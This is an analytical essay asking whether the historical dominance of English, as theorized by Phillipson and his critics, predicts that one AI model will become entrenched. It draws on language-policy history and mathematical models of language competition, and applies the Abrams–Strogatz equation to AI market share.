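# Does the Dominance of English Predict the Entrenchment of One AI Model?

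## What is linguistic imperialism, and what would it mean for an AI model to be entrenched?

Linguistic imperialism is the linguist Robert Phillipson's term for the dominance of one language when inequalities of money, institutions and prestige maintain it. His book *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992) focuses mainly on English. Phillipson argued that governments, schools and foundations put resources into English, that teachers and learners came to see it as the natural language of progress, and that other languages lost ground as a result.

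A small number of AI models now write, translate and answer questions for people across the world. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the maker of ChatGPT wants its models to behave, refers to systems with "hundreds of millions of users". If money and prestige can keep a language dominant for generations, similar forces might keep one AI model dominant, along with the language it works best in and the values its developer gave it. Whether they would do so depends on the details of Phillipson's theory and on what in an AI model could persist.

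### Phillipson's theory

In Phillipson's working definition, English stays dominant through "the establishment and continuous reconstitution of structural and cultural inequalities" between it and other languages. *#1606. 英語言語帝国主義,言語差別,英語覇権* (2013), a post on hellog, a Japanese blog about the history of English, reproduces the passage and his explanation of its terms. Structural inequalities are material, such as institutions and budgets. Cultural inequalities are immaterial, such as attitudes to a language or principles for teaching it. "Continuous reconstitution" implies that people have to keep renewing both, for example by budgeting for English each year and training new teachers in the same methods. This is a weaker claim than saying that English can never lose its place.

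People can help maintain the dominance of English without being cynical. Phillipson wrote that the ideas prevailing among English teachers are a varied set of norms and experiences, not simply a crude "deliberate manipulation." A teacher who promotes English out of sincere conviction can have the same effect on other languages as one who does so cynically.

*Linguistic imperialism* (Rose and Conama, 2017) sets out seven features of linguistic imperialism that Phillipson listed in 2012. It favours one language over another, much as racism and sexism favour one group of people. Phillipson, following the linguist Tove Skutnabb-Kangas, calls this linguicism. It is structural, in that the dominant language receives more resources and infrastructure. It is ideological, because people internalise the belief that the dominant language is superior until it seems normal. It shares its structure with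 imperialism in culture, education, the media and politics. It is exploitative, producing injustice between those who use the dominant language and those who do not. It is subtractive, in that people learn the dominant language at the expense of others. Finally, people contest and resist it for all these reasons.

Rose and Conama applied the list to the treatment of Irish Sign Language in Ireland rather than to the usual case of English abroad. Irish schools for Deaf children long followed oralism, banning signing for pupils they thought capable of speech because they mistakenly believed it would hold speech back. Ireland had one interpreter for every hundred Deaf people, while Sweden had one for every twenty-five. The features on the list evidently apply outside the spread of English. But Rose and Conama concede that while it is easy to argue that linguistic imperialism exists, it is much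 harder to prove that anyone intended the resulting disadvantages. Critics such as the linguist Bernard Spolsky doubt that anyone planned the spread of English. Intent matters less for a forecast about AI, since a product can become hard to leave without anyone intending it.

The subtractive feature also needs care, because people can learn a dominant language without losing their own. *Myths and Realities of ‘Global’ English* (Phillipson, 2017) contrasts two outcomes. Universities in the Nordic countries and Germany have tried to add English while keeping their national languages in full scholarly use, an approach Phillipson approves of. In Singapore, where English is the sole medium of schooling, more than half the population now uses it at home, and competence in other languages has shrunk. He writes that whether English adds to other languages or replaces them in a given place is an empirical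 question. When a person starts writing with an AI model, it is likewise an empirical question whether the model's habits add to that person's range or replace part of it.

### The campaign for English after 1945

Phillipson's main historical example is the promotion of English teaching by Britain and the United States after the Second World War. He traces the idea to a 1943 speech at Harvard in which Winston Churchill proposed spreading the two countries' common language more widely and predicted that "the empires of the future are the empires of the mind".

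Twelve years later the British Minister of Education put the case to the Cabinet in a secret memorandum, *The Teaching of English Overseas* (1955). He wrote that English could become "the first truly world-language", the second language of every school and university that taught one. He guessed that Britain had no more than a generation to bring this about. India might build up scholarship in Hindi, the Arab world might build up its own around Egypt's universities, or science might reach the new nations in Russian. He called technical education "the bait" that drew those nations to English, and he expected British industry and defence to benefit once they studied engineering in English. He also wanted to remove any suspicion of propaganda for the British way of life, because he thought foreigners preferred their own culture and wanted "straight education with a practical end in view".

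Britain then put money and staff into teaching English abroad. According to a minister's statement in Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament's debates, the British Council had English specialists working in India, Pakistan and Ceylon by December 1957. The Council is the state-backed body that promotes British culture and the English language abroad. Edinburgh University had just opened a School of Applied Linguistics to train people in teaching English. The government planned more textbooks, as well as scholarships for 15 people from the Commonwealth, and the BBC was to expand its radio courses substantially. The Council's provision for 1964–65 rose by nearly £1 million, with a substantial part going to English teaching (Hansard, 1964). The Ford Foundation, an American charity, was also paying for English-language projects in 38 countries by the mid-1960s, Phillipson reports in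 *English to transform the students whole world*, a short account for SAT-Amikaro.

The campaign also had a cultural side. Phillipson quotes a confidential report on an Anglo-American conference held in Cambridge in 1961, where one participant said that teaching English "may permanently transform the students' whole world". Another warned that a ministry of education under nationalist pressure might be a poor judge of its own country's interests. The tone had softened by 2010, when David Graddol, a consultant to the British Council, described English as a "basic skill" that every child requires. Phillipson objects that this wording makes English look like arithmetic, which is useful to everyone and belongs to no one, and hides the British interest in selling it. This is what he means by internalised prestige, where people no longer see English as a choice.

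These documents show that two governments tried to spread English, but not that their efforts caused its spread. The 1955 memorandum describes the young nations as already "asking for English", and a minister quoted in Hansard (1962) called the scale of the British effort "quite inadequate". Phillipson did not claim there was a plot. A hostile review, *Ironising the Myth of Linguicism*, quotes him as finding "no evidence to support a simplistic conspiracy theory" in a Cabinet report of 1956, only mixed motives, with national interests coming first.

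A language can stay dominant while its best-known supplier loses ground, as the British Council's recent history shows. The Council's income reached £1,010 million in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the financial sustainability of the British Council* (2026). Government grants supplied only about 15% of that, and the largest source was English teaching and exams, for which learners pay. Yet the Council has lost £184 million since the start of the pandemic and intends to close its operations in 11 countries, partly because it faces more competition, especially from online platforms, in selling English. English might likewise stay dominant while any one AI company loses ground.

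### How an AI model gets its behaviour

The relevant models are general-purpose ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Several layers determine what such a model writes, and different people control different layers.

The developer begins with training data, which includes web pages, books, computer code and other text, far more than a person could read. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. If it gave the true continuation a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. A procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over an enormous number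 of fragments. Whatever is most common in the data therefore has the most influence on the weights. If the data contains far more English than Yoruba, the model is trained far more on predicting English, even if nobody chose this.

A model at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. The developer supplies examples of good answers, or has people or other models rate the model's answers, and changes the weights so that the preferred kinds of answer become more likely. Much of a model's manner, many of its values and most of its refusals come from post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German technology site heise online, reports that improvements in what models can do also increasingly depend on it.

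After release, a model's weights ordinarily stay the same until the developer changes them. A conversation does not alter them, although the developer may later use it as training data. Everyone who uses the same version uses copies of the same weights, and the developer can replace them overnight, which no ministry or academy can do with a language.

The company running a product can add instructions on top of the model's weights, in text placed before the conversation that sets the model's role, its tone and what it should avoid. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, when instructions conflict, OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the businesses that build products on its models, then the user's. Most of the guidelines are defaults that a business or a user can override. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that the defaults cover honesty,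 factuality, personality and style, among other things, and that OpenAI keeps revising them. The Model Spec states what OpenAI wants, but a model may fall short of it, so Guo and Wolfe built tests to measure how closely the models comply.

The product around the model has its own defaults, such as which model is preselected in a menu or whether the service remembers earlier conversations. A user who dislikes American spelling can quickly get British spelling by asking for it, but cannot change most of what post-training put into the weights unless the developer has published them for others to modify.

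### Dominance, entrenchment and lock-in

A model is dominant if it holds by far the largest share of use at a given time, which implies little about its share a year later. Entrenchment is dominance that persists because it is hard to reverse, even when a better alternative exists. Suppose a rival model would be worth *g* more to a user, and the burden of switching, in money, time, lost data and broken habits, is *c*. The user stays with the worse model whenever *c* is larger than *g*. A dominant model is entrenched when this holds for most of its users. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which no likely increase in *g* or fall in *c* would end the dominance for a very long time, if ever.

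The minister's memorandum of 1955 shows why the difference matters. He thought English was ahead but could still lose, and he asked for money to make its lead harder to reverse. Phillipson's definition, with its stress on renewal, describes entrenchment. It doesn't justify predicting lock-in, and some of the most ambitious claims about AI, that it could fix one set of values for ages, need other arguments.

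What might be entrenched also varies. It could be a language, such as English as against Hindi or Swahili, or one variety of English, such as American. It could be values, meaning what a model treats as fair, admirable or off limits when it gives advice. It could also be defaults, the settings and habits that users could change but mostly leave alone. Any of these could become entrenched without the others, whatever happens to any one company. If a dozen firms shared the market evenly in 2040 and all their models worked best in English, English might be deeply entrenched even though no model was dominant. If one firm instead held nine-tenths of the market with a model equally good in two hundred languages, that model might be entrenched, but English would have gained little from it. Evidence that AI entrenches English may therefore be no evidence that one AI model will become entrenched,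 and vice versa.

"One model" is ambiguous in a way that the name of a language is not. It can mean a particular set of weights, or a product that keeps its name while its weights change, as ChatGPT's have many times.

### Seven tests for the analogy

The dominance of English helps predict the entrenchment of an AI model only if the mechanism that made English dominant also operates for AI models. Shared features such as worldwide reach, American money and a reputation as the thing an ambitious person ought to master are no basis for a prediction. English is more useful to each speaker because others speak it. If an AI model does not become more useful to each user when others use it, then this reason for expecting English to last is no reason to expect the model to last. A mechanism may also carry over but strengthen something else, such as English itself, without strengthening any one company.

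Some of Phillipson's seven features are not mechanisms in this sense. Exploitation, for example, is a judgement about justice, and a model could become entrenched without exploiting anyone. Only the causes of lasting dominance have to carry over from English to AI models, and seven questions cover them.

1. Do users pull one another towards one model? This is the network effect, the gain that each user gets when more people use the same thing. It counts in favour of one entrenched model only if the gain stops at that model's edge and does not extend to users of its rivals.

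2. Is leaving costly? Adults need years to learn a new language well. The matching quantity for AI is the switching cost *c*, for individuals and also for businesses that have built software around a model.

3. Do resources favour one language? This is Phillipson's structural feature applied to training data, research money and testing. A positive answer supports the claim about English and leaves the claim about one model where it was.

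4. Do rival models share values? If they do, a user who leaves one developer for another takes up much the same outlook, and values could become entrenched in a fiercely competitive market. If they differ, competition preserves some variety.

5. Do users absorb a model's language and values? Internalised prestige did much of the work in Phillipson's account. The evidence to look for is a change in how people write or think after using a model, preferably one that outlasts the session.

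6. Does the effect feed itself? Parents who adopt a language raise children who speak it. The equivalent for AI would be a feedback loop, in which people influenced by models produce the text and the ratings that shape later models.

7. Does the effect survive replacement of the weights? The history of languages offers no direct precedent, because nobody has ever been able to replace English with a revised version overnight. If a model's hold on its users lies in the weights, the developer can end it with an update. If it lies in users' habits, in the stock of text or in the developer's own methods, a new set of weights may inherit it.

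## Does the theory explain the spread of English, and do dominant languages last?

Both sides of this dispute accept that Britain and the United States promoted English, but they disagree about how much the promotion mattered. If English would have spread anyway, a forecaster can learn little from the British Council's budgets and would do better to watch trade, migration and military power.

### Policy, by-product or choice

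Bernard Spolsky and Gibson Ferguson, two scholars of language policy, think English spread because Britain built an empire and the United States then became a superpower, which gave English speakers advantages without any organised language policy. Rose and Conama report that Spolsky also finds it too hard to believe that anyone intended the spread of English, because that would make it one of the most successful feats of language management ever seen.

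Phillipson replied in 2007 that Spolsky had inferred causes from a selective range of places. He also objected to Spolsky's claim that the remaining superpower had used English "unselfconsciously", and called the neglect of contrary evidence a conspiracy of silence. The Cabinet memorandum of 1955 supports him here, since its author was clearly conscious of promoting English. But to show that the promotion worked, one would have to compare how much English people use now with how much they would use if no government had promoted it, which nobody can observe.

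Phillipson's account is also less top-down than his critics suggest. He writes that linguistic imperialism involves "a mix of push and pull factors", with pressure from inside a country as well as from abroad. In earlier work he listed fifteen factors behind the growing use of English in Europe. This is more believable than an explanation based on two governments, but harder to tell apart from Spolsky's. Once Phillipson grants that people want English, the dispute is over where that demand comes from. In his 1992 book he wrote that the rich English-speaking countries had "largely created and orchestrated" it.

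Joseph Bisong rejected that claim from a Nigerian perspective in the mid-1990s. He argued that Nigerian parents send their children to English-medium schools so that the children grow up multilingual, and that anyone who calls these parents victims is distorting the evidence to fit a thesis. Nigeria has several hundred languages. People who speak the smaller ones often feel dominated by speakers of Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba, and some prefer English for that reason.

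Other writers describe the spread of English as appropriation, meaning that people take over the language and use it for their own ends. Textbooks in Cameroon teach English through lessons on traditional medicine and rule by emirs. In Pakistan, the chairman of the Punjab Textbook Board said openly that its English books were meant to instil a love of Islamic values. In these cases English spread without the values of the countries that exported it.

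Some Nigerian scholars are less content with English than Bisong is. Ayoola and Soneye (2016) accept that English seemed a logical, cheap and convenient official language at independence in 1960, but they think it is time to revisit the choice. They cite the view that its official use has contributed to the decline of most indigenous Nigerian languages. Both they and Bisong could be right, because each family may choose sensibly for itself while the families' combined choices weaken languages they would like to keep.

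### Could any evidence count against the theory?

The applied linguist Alan Davies made the most damaging charge in *Ironising the Myth of Linguicism*, his review of Phillipson's 1992 book: the theory fits whatever a former colony does. According to Davies, if its people adopt English and go on wanting it, Phillipson has to reply that they have been talked into acting against their own interests, while if they reject English, that counts as resistance, which the theory also predicts.

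Davies thought there was already historical evidence to the contrary. Burma, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Malaysia all rejected English and later restored it by local decision. He knew Nepal first-hand. In the early 1970s its government banned English-medium schooling as part of building a nation around Nepali. Middle-class parents responded by sending their children to English-medium schools across the border in Darjeeling, and the government lifted the ban in the 1980s.

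Davies and two colleagues then surveyed English teaching in Nepal's schools. No teacher in their sample could read unsimplified English adequately, and they advised the government not to start the subject until well into secondary school. Officials wanted it as early as possible. Most children got only two or three years of schooling, so a late start would have closed English to the poor, while an early one at least gave the appearance of equal opportunity. The British experts were recommending less English and the local government insisted on more, the opposite of what one would expect from Phillipson's account. Davies allowed that the officials might themselves have been victims of hegemony (a ruling group's hold over people who have come to share its beliefs), but asked "how can we tell".

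Davies also checked one of Phillipson's historical claims against its source. Phillipson argued that a 1961 Commonwealth conference at Makerere in Uganda had fixed the doctrines of English teaching for decades, including the doctrine that an earlier start is always better. Davies points out that the conference report recommends an early start only "when this is of advantage to the child". Between a third and a half of the research topics it proposed concerned the learners' own languages and cultures. But Davies concedes that very little British aid went to those languages afterwards, so Phillipson may have misread the conference and still been right about where the money went.

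Phillipson has repeatedly denied that his theory alleges a conspiracy, and calls the charge "simply a put-down" that saves critics from examining strategic decisions. Barnard, reviewing Phillipson's 2009 collection *Linguistic Imperialism Continued*, was not quite persuaded. A dictionary defines a conspiracy as an agreement to do something criminal, illegal or reprehensible, and Phillipson's evidence does suggest agreements among governments, examination boards, publishers and language schools. Barnard thought that whether these amount to a conspiracy may depend on whether one finds them reprehensible. He also complained that Phillipson tends to make a telling point, support it and move on without asking whether his opponents might have a valid argument.

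In a 1997 passage that the linguist Haberland quotes, Phillipson gives a better answer to the charge that nothing could prove him wrong. He wrote that English was expanding across western Europe "in hegemonic ways", but that whether this amounted to linguistic imperialism in any given country was an empirical question, and the answer would probably be no. The theory is therefore not empty, since Phillipson himself expected it to fail across western Europe, but there is no agreed way to measure when it has failed.

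Cleary, in *Can theories of 'linguistic imperialism' be falsified?*, proposed a test for a Malaysian university. It would partly measure how far students feel obliged to learn a language for practical purposes. This measure could at least come out low. But it would not distinguish a student misled by propaganda from one who had correctly concluded from job advertisements that they needed the language, because both would report feeling obliged. The Nepalese ban has a similar weakness as a test. It removed English from the schools, but did not remove the jobs and foreign universities that made parents want it.

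Henry Widdowson, another applied linguist, objected that if the English language itself controlled its users' minds, nobody could challenge that control. Yet people often use English to criticise its dominance, as Phillipson does.

Widdowson's argument works against the claim that a language determines what its speakers can think. Phillipson mostly attributes the control to what Skutnabb-Kangas calls "ideologies, structures and practices", rather than to the language itself. But he also quotes with approval Jürgen Trabant's remark that English carries "a particular vision of the world", and Pierre Bourdieu's worry about being brainwashed by its linguistic patterns. A language could make some thoughts easier to express than others and still leave its speakers free to object. Widdowson's argument does not refute that weaker claim, and only measuring what people write or think could settle it.

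### The test on Irish Sign Language

Rose and Conama made one of the few attempts to check Phillipson's list of features one at a time. For six of the seven features, they searched official reports, parliamentary debates, school rules, government websites and earlier research for evidence for or against each one in the treatment of Irish Sign Language. They did not test the seventh, resistance, separately.

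| Feature | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one language, much as racism favours one group | A state inquiry into child abuse found in 2009 that schools had at times enforced speech-only teaching too severely. | Ireland had begun to train interpreters, the first of whom graduated in 1994. |
| More resources for the dominant language | The government rejected a bill to recognise the sign language in 2014, citing scarce resources. | The state paid tutors to teach signing to families at home, reaching about 100 families by 2007. |
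| Belief that the dominant language is superior | Deaf pupils could skip Irish but not English, and mostly spent the free hours on more English. | They found none. |
| Links with education, culture, the media and politics | Schools offered the language only in a vocational certificate that universities did not accept for entry. | The education department was piloting a short course for younger pupils. |
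| Exploitation and injustice | Parliament denied an interpreter to 100 Deaf people who were there to follow questions about cuts to the Irish Deaf Society. | Equality and disability laws protected individuals to some extent. |
| Learning the dominant language at the expense of the other | Doctors and teachers still often advised parents of deaf children not to learn to sign. | Schools had moved away from speech-only teaching. |

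Rose and Conama concluded that all six features were present. The record of mistreatment is hard to dispute, but it supports some features better than others. The evidence they give for exploitation, for instance, shows that Deaf people have been shut out of public life, but not that English speakers have gained from it.

Rose and Conama admit that critics could accuse them of cherry-picking, as Phillipson accused Spolsky. They say they found very little that counted against the theory, and they invite others to look. This kind of search can show that a case fits a description, but not what caused the case, because it includes no other case for comparison. Speech-only teaching reached Ireland from continental Europe, where deaf children had to speak French, German or Italian. So the same features would probably appear wherever hearing people ran the schools, whatever the national language.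 Rose and Conama may have documented the dominance of speech over signing, with English being only the spoken language that Ireland happened to use.

Intent is a further difficulty. Following Skutnabb-Kangas, they infer intent when authorities continue a policy after learning of the harm. That is a reasonable standard for blame, but it does little to explain how a language came to dominate, since a government can let a harmful policy continue out of indifference.

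Ireland legally recognized Irish Sign Language in December 2017, a few months after Rose and Conama's paper appeared. They had warned that recognition might not be enough. Finland has a law to promote its sign languages, yet education in them is declining. Most deaf children now attend ordinary schools, often without deaf classmates, and about 80% of deaf children in northern Europe receive cochlear implants. A dominant language can therefore keep gaining ground even after official policy begins to support a minority language.

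### How long dominance has lasted

Latin is the usual example of a language that outlived its empire. The last Roman emperor in the West lost his throne in 476, but Isaac Newton published his *Principia* in Latin in 1687, Hungary kept Latin as its official language until 1844, and Catholic priests generally said Mass in it until the 1960s. By then it had been nobody's mother tongue for more than a thousand years. Everyday Latin had changed into Spanish, French, Italian and their relatives, and in North Africa Arabic had replaced it. The Church and the universities kept written Latin in use by teaching it to each new generation of clergy and scholars. This is close to what Phillipson means by continuous renewal, though the state that first spread the language was long gone.

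French was the language of diplomacy for a shorter time. France and the Habsburg emperor wrote their peace treaty in French at Rastatt in 1714, and French remained the usual language of European treaties for about two centuries. The Treaty of Versailles in 1919 gave the English and French texts equal authority. Phillipson notes that English later replaced French as the default working language of the European Union too. The French government's language office complained in 2006 that French was becoming a language people translate into and no longer one in which officials produce ideas. The Union kept using English after the United Kingdom left in 2020.

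German lost its place in science faster. Before the First World War, a serious chemist or physicist anywhere had to read German. After the war, the victors' scientists set up an International Research Council and kept Germany out until 1926. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars, many of whom went on to work in English in Britain and the United States. Phillipson adds that American foundations were paying for research in Europe between the wars, which helped English take over. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg published his founding paper on quantum mechanics in German in the *Zeitschrift für Physik*. That journal closed in 1997, and its successor publishes in English. In *Translinguale wissenschaftliche Kommunikation*, written in German, Seidlhofer discusses her fellow linguist Helmut Gruber, who treats the falling value of German as a language of science as a plain fact.

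Belgian rule had left French as the language of Rwanda's schools and offices. After the genocide of 1994, many of the exiles who came home to govern had grown up in English-speaking Uganda. In October 2008 the cabinet ordered schools to teach in English instead of French, and a year later Rwanda joined the Commonwealth. Kate Spowage, who has written a book on the policy, sees it as a local elite's way of securing its own authority, rather than as a British plan or a popular movement. Almost all Rwandans went on speaking Kinyarwanda at home.

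Ireland has tried for a century to reverse the dominance of English, with modest results. English rule had pushed Irish back mostly to the western coast by independence in 1922. The new state made Irish compulsory in all schools and tried to restore it as the country's main language, but by 1965 it had given up that aim in favour of bilingualism. A 2003 law obliged public bodies to provide services in Irish, and the European Union made it an official working language in 2007. Rose and Conama put the number who used it daily outside education at 21,631 in the 2011 census, or 0.47% of the population. Other published counts from that census are about 77,000, which is still under 2%. Schools have taught many teenagers some Irish, but this has not led parents to speak it to their babies.

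### Losing a role and losing a mother tongue

French and German lost their role as languages that foreigners, such as Swedish chemists or Turkish diplomats, learned for work, but people in Paris and Berlin still spoke them to their children. Irish lost its place in the home, which has proved far harder to reverse.

The reason is probably that the two kinds of use pass from one generation to the next in different ways. Somebody has to decide to learn a lingua franca, a language that people use because they do not share a mother tongue. People usually learn one at school or as adults, and they choose it for the people they expect to meet. Mathematical models of language competition similarly assume that a language with more speakers attracts more learners. If expectations change, the next group of students can learn something else, and a government can force the change in a single school year,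 as Rwanda's did. Children learn a mother tongue without any such decision, as long as their parents keep using it. Once parents stop, reviving it means asking adults to raise children in a language they speak less well than their own. Hebrew is the great success, but its revivers had an advantage that the Irish lacked, because Jewish immigrants to Palestine spoke many different languages and needed a common one.

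English dominates mainly as a lingua franca, and most of its users have another first language. Its worldwide position is therefore closer to that of French in 1900 than to that of English in Ireland. In exceptions such as Singapore, where English has become a home language, its position should be more secure.

### What the theory could predict

Phillipson's theory implies that a dominant language should last while institutions keep renewing it and weaken when they stop. Latin and German fit this prediction well, but French doesn't, because France never stopped promoting it. The Alliance Française has taught French abroad since 1883, throughout the period when French was losing its place in diplomacy. Nepal also fits poorly, because demand for English continued after the state withdrew its support. Both cases favour Spolsky's view that a language follows power and opportunity, and that promotion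 makes a smaller difference.

The theory does not predict how long any of this takes. French led European diplomacy for about two hundred years, while Latin served European scholars for well over a thousand years after Rome fell. German-language science lost its readers within a few decades. People remember these cases because something dramatic happened, so they can't be averaged into a typical rate. English has been the leading world language since about 1945, and eighty years is consistent with any of these histories.

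Someone who applied Phillipson's list to chemistry in 1910 would have found German thoroughly entrenched. The best-funded institutes used it, it had great prestige, and foreign students assumed they would have to learn it. None of this would have helped them foresee the outbreak of war in 1914 or the Nazi takeover in 1933, both of which weakened German's position in science.

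## Do AI users pull one another towards one model, as speakers do towards one language?

Each foreign chemist who learned German before the First World War gave the next one a slightly better reason to do the same. If this network effect also applied to users of an AI model, a better rival could fail merely because it had too few users.

### What a learner gains from other speakers

The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan treats languages as goods that become more valuable as more people learn them. A summary of his book *Words of the World* (2001) by Letterenfonds, the Dutch foundation for literature, compares them to cable networks. People therefore mostly learn "upward", as he puts it in the book. Speakers of a small language learn the national one and speakers of the national one learn English, while few people learn in the other direction. He thinks this can even set off stampedes, in which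 a community abandons its native language.

De Swaan also proposed a measure of this pull in *Language and culture in Transnational society* (1999). A language's communication value, or Q-value, is the share of people who speak it multiplied by the share of multilingual people who speak it. Multilingual speakers are counted separately because they can pass messages on to groups that someone who learns the language cannot reach directly. When the European Union had 23 official languages, English had a Q-value of 0.194 there, compared with 0.045 for German and 0.036 for French.

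The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gives an example in *Europe's three language problems*. Of every hundred people, 75 speak only Chinese, 20 speak only English, and 5 speak English and a third language. English has a Q-value of 25/100 × 5/5, or 0.25. Chinese has a Q-value of 75/100 × 0/5, or 0, because no multilingual person speaks it. An outsider should therefore learn English, even though three-quarters of people speak Chinese.

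Van Parijs finds this implausible, and his next example counts more heavily against the measure. If 25 of the Chinese speakers learn English, the number of English speakers doubles and the Q-value of English rises to 0.5, but that of Chinese jumps to 0.625, because 25 of the 30 multilingual people now speak it. By this measure, the outsider should switch to Chinese just as English becomes more useful. Van Parijs would instead measure how likely a learner is to meet speakers of each language. De Swaan replied that this likelihood cannot explain why former colonial languages spread in newly independent countries, where only a small elite spoke them at first. Both accept that a learner gains from the people who already speak a language.

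Someone who learns a language also benefits the people they can then talk to, but has no reason to take that benefit into account. *Bilingualism and Network Externalities* (Church and King, 1993) showed that people may make inefficient choices about learning languages as a result. *Foreign Languages Acquisition* (Gabszewicz, Ginsburgh and colleagues, 2011) sets out the model behind this result. In the model, each person's benefit is the number of people with whom they share a language, and the cost of learning a second one is the same for everyone.

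Suppose that 60 people speak one language and 40 another, and that learning the other language costs as much as 70 conversation partners are worth. A minority speaker would gain only 60 partners and a majority speaker only 40, so nobody learns. If all 40 minority speakers learned anyway, they would each lose the value of 10 partners, or 400 in total, while the 60 majority speakers would each gain 40 partners without having to learn a language, or 2,400 in total. A subsidy that led the minority to learn would therefore leave the two groups better off overall. It should go to learners of the majority language, because teaching the majority the minority's language would connect the same people but take 60 courses instead of 40. Church and King likewise found that a subsidy which treats everyone in a language group alike is warranted only for learning the majority language.

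If everyone finds the other community's language equally hard to learn, either nobody learns or one whole community learns and the other does not. If some people learn more easily than others, as Gabszewicz and colleagues assume, only the better learners in each community may learn the other's language. The more people in one community who do so, the less the other community gains from learning in return.

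### When one language drives out another

None of this describes how a language loses ground over time. The best-known model of that process comes from the mathematicians Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*. It has two languages, X and Y, and everyone speaks exactly one of them. In the form that Stauffer and Schulze give in *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages*, the equation is

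dx/dt = (1 − x)xᵃs − x(1 − x)ᵃ(1 − s)

*x* is the share of people who speak X, so 1 − *x* is the share who speak Y, and d*x*/d*t* is the rate at which X's share changes over time *t*. The status of X, *s*, is between 0 and 1 and represents the social and economic opportunities that X offers. The status of Y is 1 − *s*. The exponent *a* determines how a language's share of speakers affects its pull. The first term is the flow of people from Y to X, and the second is the flow from X to Y.

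Taking out the common factor makes the role of *a* easier to see:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[s xᵃ⁻¹ − (1 − s)(1 − x)ᵃ⁻¹]

X grows when the bracket is positive. If *a* is above 1, the bracket gets larger as *x* rises, so a language gains speakers more easily as its share grows. The two flows balance at one share, but any small shift away from it grows until one language has all the speakers. If *a* is below 1, the bracket gets smaller as *x* rises, so shifts away from the balance shrink and both languages survive.

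Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records of endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. They estimated the exponent at about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and were surprised that it varied so little across such different regions. On this evidence, two languages in full contact cannot coexist permanently. They acknowledged that bilingual societies exist but argued that most had until recently consisted of two groups living apart. They also thought policy could help. Quebec slowed the decline of French by raising its status, and both languages survived in the model when they let *s* respond to a language's decline.

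The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Abrams and Strogatz estimated four quantities for each region (*a*, *s*, the starting share and the overall speed of change), and a model with four adjustable numbers can match most smooth declines. Blythe (2015) notes in *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* that they reported little about the quantities other than *a*. Some of the data were also indirect. Abrams and Strogatz reconstructed part of the history of Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, from the fraction of Catholic masses offered in the language. They also looked only at endangered languages, so their sample could hardly have included a pair of languages that had coexisted comfortably.

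Evidence from a wider range of languages points the other way. Marginal Revolution's *Which of the world's languages are due to disappear?* (2014) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist David Clingingsmith, who found that the size of a language does not predict its growth once it has more than about 35,000 speakers. If size always attracted speakers, the biggest languages should be growing fastest. The finding suggests that most languages above that size are not competing with another language for the same people. It does not refute Abrams and Strogatz, because their model covers only languages that are.

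### Room for bilinguals

Leaving out bilinguals is a serious omission in a place like Galicia, in north-west Spain, where most people speak both Galician and Spanish. Mira and Paredes (2005), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added them as a third group. In this version, a fraction *k* of the people who take up the other language also keep their old one. The fraction is higher when the languages are similar, as Galician and Spanish are, because their speakers can already half understand each other. The lower-status language still dies out if *k* is below some minimum value, but above it the bilingual group persists and keeps the language alive, even when *a* is above 1.

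Their fit to Galician data from before 1978, when political support began to raise the language's status, gave *a* = 1.50, *k* = 0.80 and a status for Galician of only 0.26. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) describes a fit to a 2008 survey, with *a* = 1.31, *k* = 0.71 and the two languages almost equal in status, at 0.46 and 0.54. This second fit implies that both languages can survive, although the local figures for some parts of Galicia imply that the weaker one will disappear. The survey relied on people's own descriptions of what they speak, and Seoane and Mira counted anyone who did not claim to use only one language as bilingual.

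Other modellers have found that bilinguals make coexistence harder. *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (Patriarca, Castelló and colleagues, 2012) reviews a version in which both languages survive if *a* is below a threshold, and adding bilinguals lowers that threshold from 1 to 0.63. The results differ because only monolinguals give others a reason to become bilingual in that version, whereas in Mira's later work bilinguals attract people as strongly as monolinguals do. Seoane and Mira conclude that coexistence depends on people seeing a bilingual as a speaker of the other language.

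Models can also produce coexistence without relying on bilinguals. In *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence*, Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues (2024) did so by adding the effects of memory and learning to the original model.

### The same equation with AI models in it

Applying this equation to AI is only an illustration. Let *x* be the share of people using a challenger, and let *s* be the challenger's quality, price and reputation relative to the incumbent's.

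When *a* is 1.31, a challenger with 10% of users needs about twice the incumbent's status to win. A challenger with a status of 0.6, one and a half times the incumbent's, needs a starting share above about 21%. Below that, it loses all its users despite its higher status. When *a* is 0, other people's choices have no effect and the equation reduces to d*x*/d*t* = *s* − *x*. The same challenger then settles at 60% of users from any starting share.

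| Exponent *a* | A challenger with status 0.6 | Status, as a multiple of the incumbent's, with which 10% of users is enough to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 60% from any start | None, since the two always share the users |
| 0.5 | Settles at 69% from any start above zero | None, since the two always share the users |
| 1 | Takes over from any start above zero | Anything above 1 |
| 1.06 | Takes over from a start above about 0.1% | 1.14 |
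| 1.31 | Takes over from a start above about 21% | 1.98 |
| 1.56 | Takes over from a start above about 33% | 3.4 |

The results differ greatly between *a* = 1.06 and *a* = 1.56, which lie one standard deviation below and above Abrams and Strogatz's estimate. Even for languages, it is therefore unclear from the data how much protection a large share provides. In the rows for 0.5 and 1, users attract other users, but this only widens the better product's lead, so a network effect can exist without protecting the incumbent. A worse incumbent can hold on only if *a* is above 1.

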